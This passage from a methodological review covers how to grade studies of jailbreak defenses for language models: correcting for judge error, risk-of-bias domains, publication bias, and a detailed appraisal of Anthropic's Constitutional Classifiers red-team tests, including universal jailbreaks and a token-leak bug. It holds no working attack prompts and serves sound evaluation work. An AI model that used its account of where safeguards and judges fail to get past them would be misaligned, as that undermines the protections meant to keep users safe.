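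How common missed successes are seems to depend on the judge and the test. *Defense-as-Skill* (2026), which proposes a defense for AI agents, describes a human check of equal numbers of supposed successes and failures. The check overturned some of the successes but none of the failures, so the ASR was too high if anything. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) found the opposite when they validated their own judge in *AI Security Leaderboard*. It missed 74 harmful answers and raised 10 false alarms, and a blind relabeling confirmed 58 of the 74 misses. Reviewers therefore can't assume that published ASRs are always too high.

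### Correcting for judge error

Epidemiologists have the same difficulty with medical tests, and they usually describe a test's errors in a different way. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the test detects, and the false-positive rate is the share of healthy people it wrongly flags. For a jailbreak judge, the true cases are the harmful answers. If θ is the true success rate, Se the judge's sensitivity and F its false-positive rate, the expected ASR is:

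$$\text{ASR} = Se \times \theta + F \times (1 - \theta)$$

Solving for θ gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

$$\theta = \frac{\text{ASR} - F}{Se - F}$$

*The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the estimator with a survey of pregnant women in East Africa. A rapid HIV test was positive for 12 of 225 women, or 5.3%. In a separate validation study, the test had detected 208 of 221 infections and wrongly flagged one of 32 uninfected women. Correcting for those error rates lowers the estimated share of women with HIV to 2.4%.

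For a jailbreak example, suppose a judge flags 30 of 100 responses. People have also labeled a separate sample, in which the judge caught 90 of 100 harmful responses and wrongly flagged 20 of 100 harmless ones. The correction gives:

$$\theta = \frac{0.30 - 0.20}{0.90 - 0.20} \approx 14\%$$

The true rate is probably less than half the reported 30%, but the corrected estimate is less certain. The 95% confidence interval is about 21% to 39% before the correction and zero to about 30% after it. The corrected interval is wider because it includes the uncertainty about the judge's error rates, which the uncorrected interval leaves out.

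Most of the extra uncertainty in this example comes from the harmless responses in the labeled sample, and in the HIV survey it comes from having only 32 uninfected women. When the true rate is low, as it should be with a good defense, nearly all responses are harmless, so a small error in the false-positive rate has a large effect on the estimate. Researchers who want to validate a judge for a strong defense should therefore label plenty of harmless responses, which the audit team wanted to avoid. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) includes free code that applies the correction and calculates the interval.

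The correction works only if the error rates from the labeled sample also hold for the main test. Edwards and colleagues note that otherwise the formula can give impossible answers, such as a negative rate. The MLCommons benchmark may have this problem. Maple, Yucel and colleagues report that their judges wrongly marked 37.9% of responses as violations and 16.4% as acceptable. If these are shares of the truly acceptable and truly violating responses, the judges should have reported a violation rate of at least 37.9% on any test. They actually reported 11.08% without jailbreaks and 18.65% with them. Their error rates must therefore have been different on the main test than on the 859 labeled responses, which came from only 15 requests, so the error rates from the labeled sample can't be used to correct the results.

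The judge's error rates also have to use the same unit as the ASR. If the ASR is the share of requests with at least one success in 50 tries, the team needs to know how often the judge is wrong about a whole set of 50, rather than its false-positive rate for single responses.

A reported ASR of zero needs particular care because the judge may have missed successful attacks. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines a judge that caught only about 20% of failures by customer-service agents. It concludes that without independent human labels, a reported rate of 0% from such a judge doesn't limit the true rate. That is right if the judge's sensitivity is unknown. If it is known to be 20%, zero flagged responses out of 100 would limit the true rate to about 15%, compared with about 3% for a perfect judge.

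### How a judge can create a false defense effect

Reviewers of defenses mostly care about the difference between the ASR with the defense and the ASR without it. A judge's errors don't cancel out in this comparison, even if the same judge scores both conditions and is equally reliable on both. Suppose a defense cuts the true success rate from 50% to 5%, and the judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 10% in both conditions. The reported ASR falls from 50% to 14%, a relative reduction of 72% instead of 90%, because false positives inflate the ASR measured with the defense.

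Multiplying both rates by the same precision wouldn't fix this, because the relative reduction would stay at 72%. Precision also changes with the true rate, as a formula in *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* makes clear:

$$\text{Precision} = \frac{Se \times \theta}{Se \times \theta + F \times (1 - \theta)}$$

In this example, the judge's precision falls from 90% without the defense to 32% with it, so most of the "successes" against the defended model are false alarms.

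The more serious problem arises when the judge's error rates differ between the defended and undefended models. Even if the judge is equally accurate on both, the comparison can be unfair because the judge may make a different mix of errors on each. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems both have a true success rate of 50% and the judge is 80% accurate on each, but the expected ASRs are 46% and 60%.

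A defense could easily cause a difference like this by changing how a model writes. Imagine that safety reminders in the system prompt make a model open its answers with an apology and a warning, but do nothing to stop it from giving harmful information. The true success rate is 40% with or without the reminders, but the judge takes many of the apologies for refusals:

| | Without defense | With defense |
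|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 40% | 40% |
| Judge's sensitivity | 95% | 55% |
| Judge's false-positive rate | 10% | 5% |
| Reported ASR | 44% | 25% |

The paper would report a relative reduction of 43% for a defense that does nothing. The Rogan–Gladen correction brings both ASRs back to 40% if it uses the right error rates for each column. But researchers who had validated the judge only on the undefended model might apply the error rates from that model to both columns. They would then estimate a true rate of about 18% with the defense, and the correction would increase the false relative reduction from 43% to 56%.

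In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) found that this can happen with real data, although the task was answering exam questions, not resisting jailbreaks. He measured a judge's quality by Youden's J, its sensitivity minus its false-positive rate, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one. On biology questions, one judge had a J of 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09 for another's. When he applied a single set of error rates to both models, the corrected comparison could favor the wrong model with high confidence. Fiedler recommends estimating J separately for each model and distrusting a shared correction if the values differ.

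No study discussed here has shown that a published jailbreak defense owes its result to this kind of error, and the Coin Flip audit didn't test any defenses. But there are good reasons to suspect that it happens. The audit cites a finding that an apology at the start of an answer could shift the preferences of safety judges by up to 98%. Chouldechova and colleagues mention a case in which judges often mistook a particular safe behavior of Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, but rarely made that mistake with other models.

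The error can also make a defense look weaker than it is. The audit team gives the example of Circuit Breakers, which trains a model to produce meaningless text when it starts to give an unsafe answer. A judge may mistake some of that text for harmful content. Filters that replace a blocked answer with a fixed refusal message should be much less vulnerable to errors in either direction, since almost any judge can recognize the message.

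Reviewers who lack separate judge error rates for the defended and undefended models can still calculate how far the judge's sensitivity would have to fall to explain the whole result. Suppose a defense cuts the reported ASR from 60% to 20%, and the judge catches 90% of harmful answers from the undefended model. Ignoring false alarms, the true rate without the defense is about 67%. If the defense had no effect, the judge would have to catch only 30% of the defended model's harmful answers, which is hard to believe unless the defense drastically changes the model's style. If the reported ASR had fallen only from 60% to 50%, a drop in sensitivity from 90% to 75% would explain it.

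## Grading the risk of bias in a defense study

A defense's reported result can be misleading if the judge is inaccurate or if the testers used weak attacks, tuned the defense on the test prompts or left out unfavorable results. Medical reviewers check for such problems with a risk-of-bias tool, a fixed set of questions they answer about every study. Barcha Correia and colleagues cataloged 88 defense studies by properties such as the reported results, language models and attack data, but they don't list risk of bias. Readers therefore can't tell from the catalog whether a reported 90% reduction in attack success came from a careful test.

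### How RoB 2 works

Cochrane's *RoB 2* (Sterne, Savović and colleagues, 2019) is the standard tool for randomized trials. It defines bias as a systematic deviation from the effect that a large, flawless randomized trial would find. Cochrane's tools replaced older ratings of "study quality", which could reward things that don't affect bias, such as calculating the sample size in advance.

Reviewers first choose one numerical result, such as a risk ratio for deaths. They assess its risk of bias in five domains: randomization, departures from the intended treatment, missing outcome data, measurement of the outcome, and selection of the reported result. In each domain they answer a few signalling questions, such as whether the people measuring the outcome knew each patient's treatment. The possible answers are "yes", "probably yes", "probably no", "no" and "no information". An algorithm converts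 the answers into a judgment of low risk, some concerns or high risk, which reviewers can override if they give reasons.

The overall judgment is generally the worst of the five domain judgments, and ratings of "some concerns" in several domains can add up to high risk. Reviewers don't average the domains, because excellent randomization doesn't correct a badly measured outcome.

Reviewers judge the risk of bias for each result, not for the whole paper. If patients knew which treatment they were getting, a trial's count of deaths could be at low risk of bias while the patients' own pain ratings were at high risk. Similarly, a defense paper's over-refusal rate may be at low risk of bias even if its ASR is not.

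### Which domains transfer

Three of the five domains carry over to defense studies with little change. Measurement of the outcome concerns the accuracy of the judge. Missing data covers attempts that crashed or that the judge refused to grade. Selection of the reported result covers choices such as which attack or number of tries to report in the abstract.

Randomization is mostly unnecessary in a defense study. Clinical trials use it to keep the sicker patients from ending up in one group, but researchers can send the same requests to the same model twice, once with the defense and once without. Randomization still matters when people attack the model, because the best attackers might all end up on one side.

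Before using the domain on departures from the intended treatment, reviewers state whether they want the effect of *assigning* a treatment or the effect of *adhering* to it. These effects differ when patients stop taking their pills, or when a filter works well but a programming error lets some answers past it. An operator deciding whether to install the filter usually needs the effect of assigning it, which includes the impact of such errors.

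RoB 2 has nothing on opponents, because a disease can't study the trial and change its behavior.

### What animal research adds

*SYRCLE's risk of bias tool for animal studies* (Hooijmans, Rovers and colleagues, 2014) offers a closer model, with ten items, half of them taken from Cochrane's original tool. In animal research, the investigators usually cause the disease themselves, and one person often assigns the treatments, measures the outcomes and analyzes the data. Hooijmans and colleagues also note that animal researchers had no central public register of protocols. Jailbreak research is similar in all these respects, and one team often builds the defense, picks the attacks and chooses the judge.

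Some of the new items concern laboratory conditions. Cages at the top of a rack can be 5°C warmer than those at the bottom, and temperature can change how toxic a drug is. If all the treated animals live on the top shelf, researchers may mistake an effect of the shelf for an effect of the drug. Reviewers therefore check whether the investigators placed the cages at random. A defense study has a similar problem if researchers test the undefended model in March and the defended one in June, and the developer updates the model in between. Alternating between the two conditions would avoid this.

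Reviews of animal stroke research found that experiments without randomization or blinding tended to report larger benefits. For example, the drug NXY-059 reduced brain damage in animals but failed in a large trial in patients, and the animal experiments without these safeguards had reported considerably larger effects than those with them. The safeguards may not explain the whole difference in reported effects, since careful laboratories may also differ from careless ones in other ways.

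A tool like this can fail when studies are poorly reported. *Next-Generation Wound Care*, a review of probiotic and related skin treatments, applied SYRCLE's tool to 40 animal studies. The reviewers had to rate all 40 "unclear" on how the investigators had assigned animals to groups, so that item couldn't help them separate good studies from bad ones.

### Seven domains for defense studies

Mai, Tran Quy and colleagues (2026), in *Not Every Input Needs Everything*, found no standard risk-of-bias tool for papers that propose machine-learning methods, so they built one for their own review of systems that route work between models. Their six domains include baselines, repeated runs and completeness of reporting. They had no need to consider attackers. An instrument for defense studies could borrow from all three tools and add what they lack:

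| Domain | First signalling question | Second signalling question |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of the test | Did the testers know how the defense worked and adjust their attempts to it? | Did they have the time, skill and incentive that the threat model allows? |
| Separation of tuning and test data | Did the developers fix every threshold and weight before seeing the test prompts? | Did the test include kinds of attack that were absent from training? |
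| Fairness of baselines | Did the researchers test the same model without the defense, or with a rival one? | Did they set up the comparison system as a careful operator would? |
| Equal attempt budgets | Did attackers get the same number of attempts in each condition? | Were their skills, tasks and rewards the same? |
| Judge validation | Did people check a sample of the judge's verdicts, including failures? | Are the judge's errors too small to change the result? |
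| Independence of the evaluators | Did people with no stake in the defense carry out the attacks? | Did such people also decide which successes counted? |
| Completeness of reported outcomes | Does the report give the over-refusal rate of the system that the testers attacked? | Does it account for every success, including any it excluded? |

A domain is rated low risk if the answers to both questions are "yes" or "probably yes", and high risk if both are "no" or "probably no". Anything else, including missing information, is rated "some concerns". As in RoB 2, a study's overall rating is that of its worst domain.

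The evidence is strongest for the first domain. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) re-tested 12 published defenses adaptively and found most of them much weaker than originally reported. Static tests are still worth running, because failing one is much stronger evidence against a defense than passing one is evidence for it. *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) audited six defenses using only fixed, publicly available prompts, and argues that appealing to adaptive tests can't excuse a defense's failure against such prompts.

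A static test may measure perfectly well how a defense handles old prompts, so one can fairly object that the test isn't biased and that the mistake comes when somebody applies the result to attackers who adapt. Medical methodologists would call that a problem of applicability, which Hooijmans and colleagues want reviewers to assess separately from bias. Reviewers can meet the objection by writing down the threat model before they answer any questions, just as RoB 2 users write down which effect they want to assess. In the example protocol's static synthesis, the first domain would not apply. In the adaptive synthesis, or for any claim about determined attackers, a static test is at high risk of bias, and the bias nearly always favors the defense.

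Tuning on the test data matters most when the test is small. Suppose a team tries 20 versions of a guard that all have a true ASR of 20%, and reports the best. With 100 prompts and independent errors, the best version will show an ASR of about 13% on average, by luck. With 5,000 prompts, it will show about 19%. The second question in this domain covers the risk that a guard may do well only on the kinds of attack it has already seen. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports such a gap in guard classifiers trained for Anthropic, and the gap was smaller for larger classifiers.

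A study with a poorly chosen baseline can credit a defense with safety that comes from the model. Pratap and colleagues ran each defense on six open models and found that, for a given type of attack, the choice of model mattered more than the choice of defense. A paper that compared a robust model with a defense to a weak model without one could therefore report a large effect for a useless defense.

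Equal budgets and judge validation matter because of the errors already described, such as comparing one attack's single response with the best of another's 392. The second question about budgets is there because of human testing, where 1,000 attempts by an expert seeking a large prize aren't equivalent to 1,000 by a curious beginner.

Independence is the hardest domain to justify. Sterne and colleagues left funding source out of RoB 2, even though it is associated with trials' results, because they expect it to act through the other domains. For instance, a company might choose a weak comparator, but reviewers would already mark the trial down for that. Hooijmans and colleagues do include a question about inappropriate influence by funders. The domain seems worth keeping for defense studies because developers make many choices that never appear in the paper, such as which attacks they tried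 and dropped. But there is little evidence that independence has a separate effect. Outsiders who re-test a defense usually also use stronger attacks, so their worse results don't isolate the effect of independence.

Completeness matters because a developer can always lower the ASR by making the model refuse more requests. Mai and colleagues judged 27% of 2,184 reports on routing to be at high risk in this domain, often because a report gave a method's accuracy but not its cost.

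### Constitutional Classifiers in the automated test

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are a good test case for the instrument because the company tested them in several ways and published a lot of detail. The classifiers are trained on examples that a language model writes according to a "constitution", a list of permitted and restricted kinds of content. One classifier screens the user's input, and another checks the chatbot's answer as it appears and can stop it partway. They are mainly meant to block *universal* jailbreaks, single methods that get detailed answers to nearly all the harmful questions in some area, in this case weapons capable of mass casualties.

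The judgments below rate each result as evidence of how much the classifiers help against attackers who adapt. The last column covers a successor from 2026.

| Domain | Automated test, 2025 | Paid testing, 2025 | Public trial, 2025 | Paid testing, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strength of the test | High | Low | Some concerns | Some concerns |
| Separation of tuning and test data | Some concerns | Low | Low | Low |
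| Fairness of baselines | Low | High | High | Some concerns |
| Equal attempt budgets | Low | Not applicable | Not applicable | High |
| Judge validation | Some concerns | Some concerns | Low | Some concerns |
| Independence of the evaluators | High | Some concerns | Some concerns | Some concerns |
| Completeness of reported outcomes | Low | Some concerns | Some concerns | Some concerns |
| Overall | High | High | High | High |

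In the automated test, Sharma and colleagues sent 5,681 jailbreak attempts to Claude 3.5 Sonnet with and without the classifiers. The classifiers cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%, a relative reduction of about 95%. The comparison was clean because both conditions used the same model, safety training and prompts. The researchers also reported that the classifiers raised refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computation required by 23.7%.

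Sharma and colleagues kept the techniques used in the test prompts out of the classifiers' training data. However, they chose the classifiers' thresholds to catch as many attempts as possible in their "jailbreaking dataset", and they don't make clear whether that dataset included the 5,681 held-out attempts. If it did, the effect was probably small, because two thresholds are hard to overfit to thousands of prompts.

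The strength of the test is a bigger concern. Some of the prompts were designed to get past classifiers, which makes the test stronger than most static ones, but nobody adapted them to the final system. Anthropic also built the defense, wrote the test and ran the judge. The main text gives no error rates for the judge, although a fall from 86% to 4.4% is too large for ordinary judge error to explain.

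All 5,681 attempts were also aimed at just ten harmful questions. Treating them as independent is a unit-of-analysis error in the terms of SYRCLE's tool, and it makes the result look too precise, as it does for papers that share AdvBench. Sharma and colleagues calculated their error bars this way, which would give the 4.4% a margin of about half a percentage point either way. If attempts at the same question had a correlation of only 0.05, the margin would be about three points, and the defense would still look very effective, but only on those ten questions.

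### Paid human testing

The paid testers attacked a different system, an earlier prototype. Anthropic invited 405 people through HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties, and about 183 actively participated over two months. They tried to get the system to answer ten questions and could earn up to $15,000. Sharma and colleagues estimate that the testers put in 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). None of their 113 reports got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. Nine reports met that standard on more than six questions.

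This was a much stronger test than the automated one. The testers knew the system's architecture, could change their approach after each refusal and, for most of the program, could resubmit after learning which answers had passed. But nobody attacked an unguarded model under the same rules, so the result doesn't show how much of the resistance came from the classifiers.

Sharma and colleagues tried to fill this gap by replaying a tenth of the testers' prompts on other versions of the system. The prompts succeeded about 14% of the time on the model with ordinary safety training and 0.5% of the time with both classifiers added. The 14% is a poor baseline because the testers had often changed the meaning of a question to get past the classifiers, which they would have had no reason to do against a model without classifiers.

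The protocol for guard classifiers requires an unguarded arm, so it would exclude the paid testing from its main comparison. It would include the automated test, which provides much less evidence about determined attackers. A review team could summarize uncontrolled human tests separately, but it shouldn't relax the rule after seeing that the human tests were more interesting.

One exclusion illustrates the difference between assigning a defense and adhering to it. A tester's report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but Sharma and colleagues traced it to a programming error that let testers receive up to 128 more tokens (word fragments) after the classifier had flagged an answer. They did not count it because the classifier had worked, but a reviewer who wants to know what happens when a company installs such a system would. Sharma and colleagues explain this exclusion fully, but they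 also excluded 28 reports as not applicable, with no further detail in the main text.

The grading probably made the defense look worse than it was. The most successful testers mainly exploited the scoring system, for instance with long answers that earned points for their length. But a claim that nobody succeeded is false if the grading missed even one success, and Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that their grading could miss real successes as well as count false ones.

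The programmer Simon Willison criticized the target itself because he thought a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would also reveal worrying gaps. The paper does report partial successes outside its headline result, including more than 30 reports that got past the defense on the easiest question.

Reviewers should also look for the refusal rate. The prototype that survived thousands of hours of attack refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so no company could sensibly have deployed it. The later system, which faced the automated test, increased refusals by 0.38 points. The paper didn't test any system that had both survived thousands of hours of attack and refused almost nothing. A single score for the whole paper would hide the fact that these results came from different systems.

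### The public trial

In February 2025, Anthropic put a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet online for a week and invited anyone to attack it. Anthropic's blog post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours in total on eight questions about chemical weapons. Four of them (one a team of two) got through all eight, and Anthropic judged that one had used a universal jailbreak and another had come close.

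All four successes came on the sixth and seventh days. If the trial had lasted only five days, Anthropic could have truthfully reported that nobody had passed. The company had also added prizes of $10,000 and $20,000 on the third day, so the late successes may reflect the money, the extra time or both. A longer trial would probably have produced more successes, since participants were still succeeding when this one ended.

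Anthropic was unusually open about checking its automatic grader. The grader refused to grade about 1% of submissions, and 10% of those for one question, but rerunning it with fixes would have changed the outcome for only 0.26% of all submissions. Staff also regraded the submissions of the two participants who had stopped one question short. The post doesn't give a refusal rate for the system being tested, which makes the result hard to compare with either earlier result.

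The results from the paid testers and the public trial are compatible. If universal jailbreaks turned up at a constant rate, the paid testers' finding none in 4,720 hours would rule out (with 95% confidence) only rates above about one per 1,600 hours. The public trial found one in 3,700 hours, which is below that limit. The systems and questions also differed, so the comparison can't show whether the later version was weaker.

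### The 2026 successor

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) used paid testers to compare four generations of the system. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight questions.

| System | Model it protected | Vulnerabilities | Queries | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 queries | Ordinary traffic refused |
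|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage | Claude Opus 4 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Production version | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The production version has the lowest rate, about a quarter of the last generation's. But it received fewer than a third as many queries, it protected a different model, and Cunningham and colleagues had changed the questions and the bounty partway through the series. They argue that the change of model matters little because the classifiers provide most of the protection, which is plausible. The unequal effort is harder to dismiss, because dividing by the number of queries adjusts for it only if every query is equally likely to succeed, and serious attackers usually need many failed queries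 before they find something that works.

The counts are also small. If the last generation and the production version were equally vulnerable and the vulnerabilities were independent, the production version would still have had at most one of the 14 about 15% of the time. The classifiers may well have improved, but these numbers alone are weak evidence of it.

No participant in the bounty program found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage system, meaning one that worked on all eight questions. According to a footnote, experts outside the program did find universal jailbreaks, with substantial effort and automated tools. A reviewer who used only the main text would record zero. For the production version, Cunningham and colleagues report no universal jailbreak in 1,736 hours of paid testing, but those testers may have lacked the outside experts' skill or tools.

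The refusal rates also need a like-for-like comparison. The production version refused 0.05%, about a third less than the 0.073% refused by Cunningham and colleagues' own rebuilt copy of the last generation. They compare it with the 0.38% in the 2025 paper, which suggests a fall of nearly 90%. Both intermediate systems refused less than the production version. The savings in computation are much clearer, as the production version needs 3.5% of the extra computation that the last generation did.

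Cunningham and colleagues also ran automated tests on about 7,000 exchanges from testers whose work they had never used for training, which is a good way to keep training and test data separate. But they then combined pairs of classifiers using the weights that gave the lowest ASR on those same exchanges. This tuning on the test set probably biased the result for their best pair only slightly, because equal weights worked almost as well.

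### Agreement between raters

Another reviewer could reasonably change some of these judgments. The automated test did include prompts designed to get past classifiers, so a more generous rater might answer "probably yes" to the first question and reduce high risk to some concerns. Reviewers usually measure such disagreement with Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here p_o is the share of studies on which two raters agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each rater uses each category. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

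Hooijmans and colleagues calculated kappa for six of SYRCLE's ten items, using two raters and 32 papers. It ranged from 0.59 for blinding of the outcome assessor to 1.0 for incomplete data. They couldn't calculate it for the other four items because the papers reported so little that every answer was "unclear". Mai and colleagues piloted their tool on 48 reports and got kappas of 0.80 for baselines and 0.66 for the overall judgment. They describe the raters as automated evaluations in one place and as reviewers in another, so these figures may not measure how well people would agree.

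Wang, Keitz and colleagues (2025), in *Development of ROBUST-RCT*, cite studies that found low agreement between users of RoB 2, even experienced ones, and attribute this to the tool's complicated algorithms and unfamiliar terms. They designed a simpler tool and tested it with junior reviewers. They removed one item from the core list after four of the first five reviewers got it wrong.

In their tool, the rater also records what happened before judging how much bias it could have caused, and defense reviewers could easily do the same. Two raters should nearly always agree that an attack had one try without the defense and 50 with it. They are more likely to disagree about whether testers had enough skill and incentive, and separating the steps lets them see where they disagree.

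Kappa can be misleading when nearly every study gets the same rating. Imagine that two raters assess the strength of the test in 50 defense studies:

| | Mostly high risk | Evenly divided |
|---|---|---|
| Both say high risk | 44 | 23 |
| Both say not high | 2 | 23 |
| They disagree | 4 | 4 |
| Agreement | 92% | 92% |
| Kappa | 0.46 | 0.84 |

The raters disagree on four studies in each case, two in each direction. Kappa is much lower in the first case because two raters who both rate nearly every study "high" will often agree by chance. The first column is more realistic for a literature full of static tests. A review team should therefore publish the full table of ratings along with kappa.

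### Domains without weights

A more basic objection is that nobody knows how much each domain matters. Under the instrument, an unvalidated judge can put a result at high risk just as a static test can, although one might shift the ASR by two points and the other by 80.

The medical tools share this weakness. Hooijmans and colleagues acknowledge that research has not validated every item in their tool or in Cochrane's original one. Wang, Keitz and colleagues used six criteria for choosing items, including empirical evidence, but none was essential. The usual response is to avoid adding the domain ratings into a total score. Hooijmans and colleagues advise against a total because the weights would be hard to justify and might differ between outcomes and reviews.

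The worst-domain rule avoids choosing weights, but it hides differences between results. All four Constitutional Classifiers results are rated at high risk, even though their faults differ and they would probably rank among the better-documented results in the field. If almost every study is at high risk overall, sorting studies by the overall judgment, as Sterne and colleagues recommend for meta-analyses, does little to distinguish them. Reviewers of defenses would do better to sort by individual domains, starting with the strength of the test, and to record the likely direction of each bias.

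A tool can also find problems that don't affect a review's conclusions. When Mai and colleagues removed the 839 reports at high risk of bias, none of their main comparisons changed direction. Either the flaws didn't matter much for those comparisons, or the remaining reports shared faults that the tool had missed.

Jailbreak researchers could settle much of this by experiment. A security team could take 20 defenses, introduce one flaw at a time, such as tuning the thresholds on the test prompts or allowing more attempts on the undefended model, and measure how much each reported reduction changes. Medical methodologists, by contrast, have to compare trials that used blinding with trials that didn't, and those trials differ in other ways. The experiment would give rough weights for at least four of the seven domains. Independence would be harder to test, because a team can't easily add or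 remove its own financial stake in a defense.

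## Checking for missing and unpublished results

If a team tests a guard classifier, finds that it barely works and doesn't publish the result, a review of the published papers will make guard classifiers look better than they are. A better search can find results that the first one missed, but results that are missing because of what they showed are harder to deal with.

### Unpublished studies and unreported results

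Suppose a team measures a guard's attack success rate (ASR) and its over-refusal rate. If both are disappointing and the team publishes nothing, reviewers miss the whole study, which is publication bias. If only the over-refusal rate is disappointing, the team may publish the ASR alone, which is outcome reporting bias. Reviewers can handle an unreported result more easily than an unpublished study, because they know which paper has the gap and can email its authors.

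Medical reviewers can assess both problems with ROB-ME, short for "risk of bias due to missing evidence". Page, Sterne and colleagues (2023), in *ROB-ME*, call it the first structured method for judging how missing evidence affects a particular meta-analysis. It has four steps:

1. Choose the meta-analyses to assess and define which results are eligible, ideally in the protocol.
2. Record whether each eligible study has a usable result and, if not, why.
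3. Consider whether whole studies could be missing because of their results.
4. Answer eight signalling questions about each meta-analysis and rate it as low risk, some concerns or high risk.

Four of the questions are about gaps in studies the team has found, and the other four are about studies it hasn't found. Several are about whether the missing results would noticeably change the combined estimate. One missing result out of 40 probably wouldn't change it much, but ten might.

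For the example protocol on guard classifiers, part of the record from step 2 might look like this:

| Study | Harmful compliance per request | Over-refusal | Likely reason for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Reported | Reported | No gap |
| B | Reported | Missing | The methods section describes a test on harmless requests, but the paper gives no result |
| C | Missing | Reported | The researchers recorded only an average over all attempts |
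| D | Reported | Missing | Unclear; the paper never mentions harmless requests |

Study B is the suspicious one because its researchers say they measured an outcome and then leave it out without explanation. Page and colleagues tell reviewers to suspect selective reporting when this happens. Study C's gap probably has nothing to do with how the guard performed.

ROB-ME doesn't cover cherry-picking when the paper still reports a result the review can use. Suppose a paper says that three judges scored the responses but gives the attack success rate from only one. If the review protocol accepts any of the three, reviewers have a usable result and should consider the choice of judge when they grade the study's risk of bias. If the protocol requires one of the other two, the result is missing and ROB-ME applies.

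### Funnel plots and Egger's regression

To look for studies that nobody has found, medical reviewers often draw a funnel plot. Each study is a dot, with its estimated effect on the horizontal axis and its standard error on the vertical axis. The standard error is the typical size of the chance error in an estimate, and it shrinks as a study gets larger. The vertical axis is upside down, so large studies are at the top, close together, and small ones spread out at the bottom. If every study estimates the same true effect and none is missing, about 95% of the dots should fall inside a triangle with these edges:

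$$\hat{\theta} \pm 1.96 \times SE$$

Here θ̂ is the combined estimate and SE is the standard error at that height on the plot. If researchers tend not to publish small studies with poor results, one bottom corner will be emptier than the other.

Egger's regression tests for this lopsidedness. For each study i, with effect y_i and standard error SE_i, it fits a straight line:

$$\frac{y_i}{SE_i} = a + b \times \frac{1}{SE_i} + \text{error}$$

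If the funnel is symmetrical, the intercept a should be close to zero. Multiplying through by the standard error shows why:

$$y_i = b + a \times SE_i + \text{error}$$

So a measures how much the effect grows as studies get less precise, and b is the effect that an enormous study would be expected to find. Imagine five trials of a drug, with the effect measured as extra patients helped per 100:

| Trial | Effect | Standard error | Effect ÷ SE | 1 ÷ SE |
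|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22 | 2 | 11.0 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 26 | 4 | 6.5 | 0.250 |
| 3 | 30 | 6 | 5.0 | 0.167 |
| 4 | 34 | 8 | 4.25 | 0.125 |
| 5 | 38 | 10 | 3.8 | 0.100 |

These numbers fit a line exactly, with a = 2 and b = 18. The plain average of the five effects is 30, but the line suggests that a very large trial would find only 18. Real results would scatter around the line. Sterne, Sutton and colleagues (2011) advise against running the test with fewer than ten studies in *Recommendations for examining and interpreting funnel plot asymmetry in meta-analyses*.

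Sterne and colleagues also warn that a lopsided funnel plot doesn't prove publication bias. Small trials found that magnesium saved lives after heart attacks, but a very large trial, ISIS-4, later found no benefit. The funnel plot of these trials is badly lopsided, but many of the favorable small trials were not statistically significant, so a preference for publishing significant results can't be the whole explanation. They suggest that the small trials may have had flawed methods, or that other treatments had improved by the time of ISIS-4.

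### Why funnel plots work poorly for jailbreak defenses

A funnel plot needs studies of many different sizes. Jailbreak papers often use 50 requests (the AdvBench subset), 100 (JailbreakBench) or 520 (all of AdvBench). The standard error of an ASR p measured on n requests is:

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

At an attack success rate (ASR) of 20%, the standard error is 5.7 percentage points for 50 requests, 4.0 for 100 and 1.8 for 520. Papers with similar ASRs would therefore form three horizontal rows on the plot instead of a funnel. Egger's regression needs variation in precision, but there is almost none within a row, and papers in different rows differ in which requests they use as well as how many. If the 50-request papers reported larger effects than the 520-request papers, the reason could be unpublished failures, or the 50 requests could be easier to defend against.

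Low success rates cause a different problem. In the next table, four imaginary defenses each face 100 requests, 80 of which succeed without a defense. The table gives each defense's benefit as an ASR and as a log odds ratio, a common scale in meta-analysis. The odds are the number of successes divided by the number of failures, and the log odds ratio is the logarithm of the ratio of the odds without the defense to the odds with it. If the two conditions are treated as separate samples, its standard error is the square root of 1/a + 1/b + 1/c + 1/d, where the letters are now the four counts of successes and failures.

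| ASR with defense | SE of the ASR | Log odds ratio | SE of the log odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 4.9 points | 1.8 | 0.32 |
| 20% | 4.0 points | 2.8 | 0.35 |
| 5% | 2.2 points | 4.3 | 0.52 |
| 1% | 1.0 point | 6.0 | 1.04 |

All four tests are the same size and none is missing. Yet on the log scale the strongest defenses have the largest standard errors, which looks just like publication bias, and Egger's regression gives an intercept of about 6.6 instead of zero. On the percentage scale, the strongest defenses have the smallest standard errors. A defense against which no attack succeeded would have a standard error of zero, although its true ASR could still be as high as 3%.

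Sterne and colleagues recommend two other tests, one by Harbord and one by Peters, that avoid the mathematical link, but these can give false alarms when the true effects differ a lot between studies. They find that only a test by Rücker has worked reasonably well in simulations when the variance of the true log odds ratios exceeds 0.1. The four imaginary defenses exceed that threshold, with a variance of about 3.

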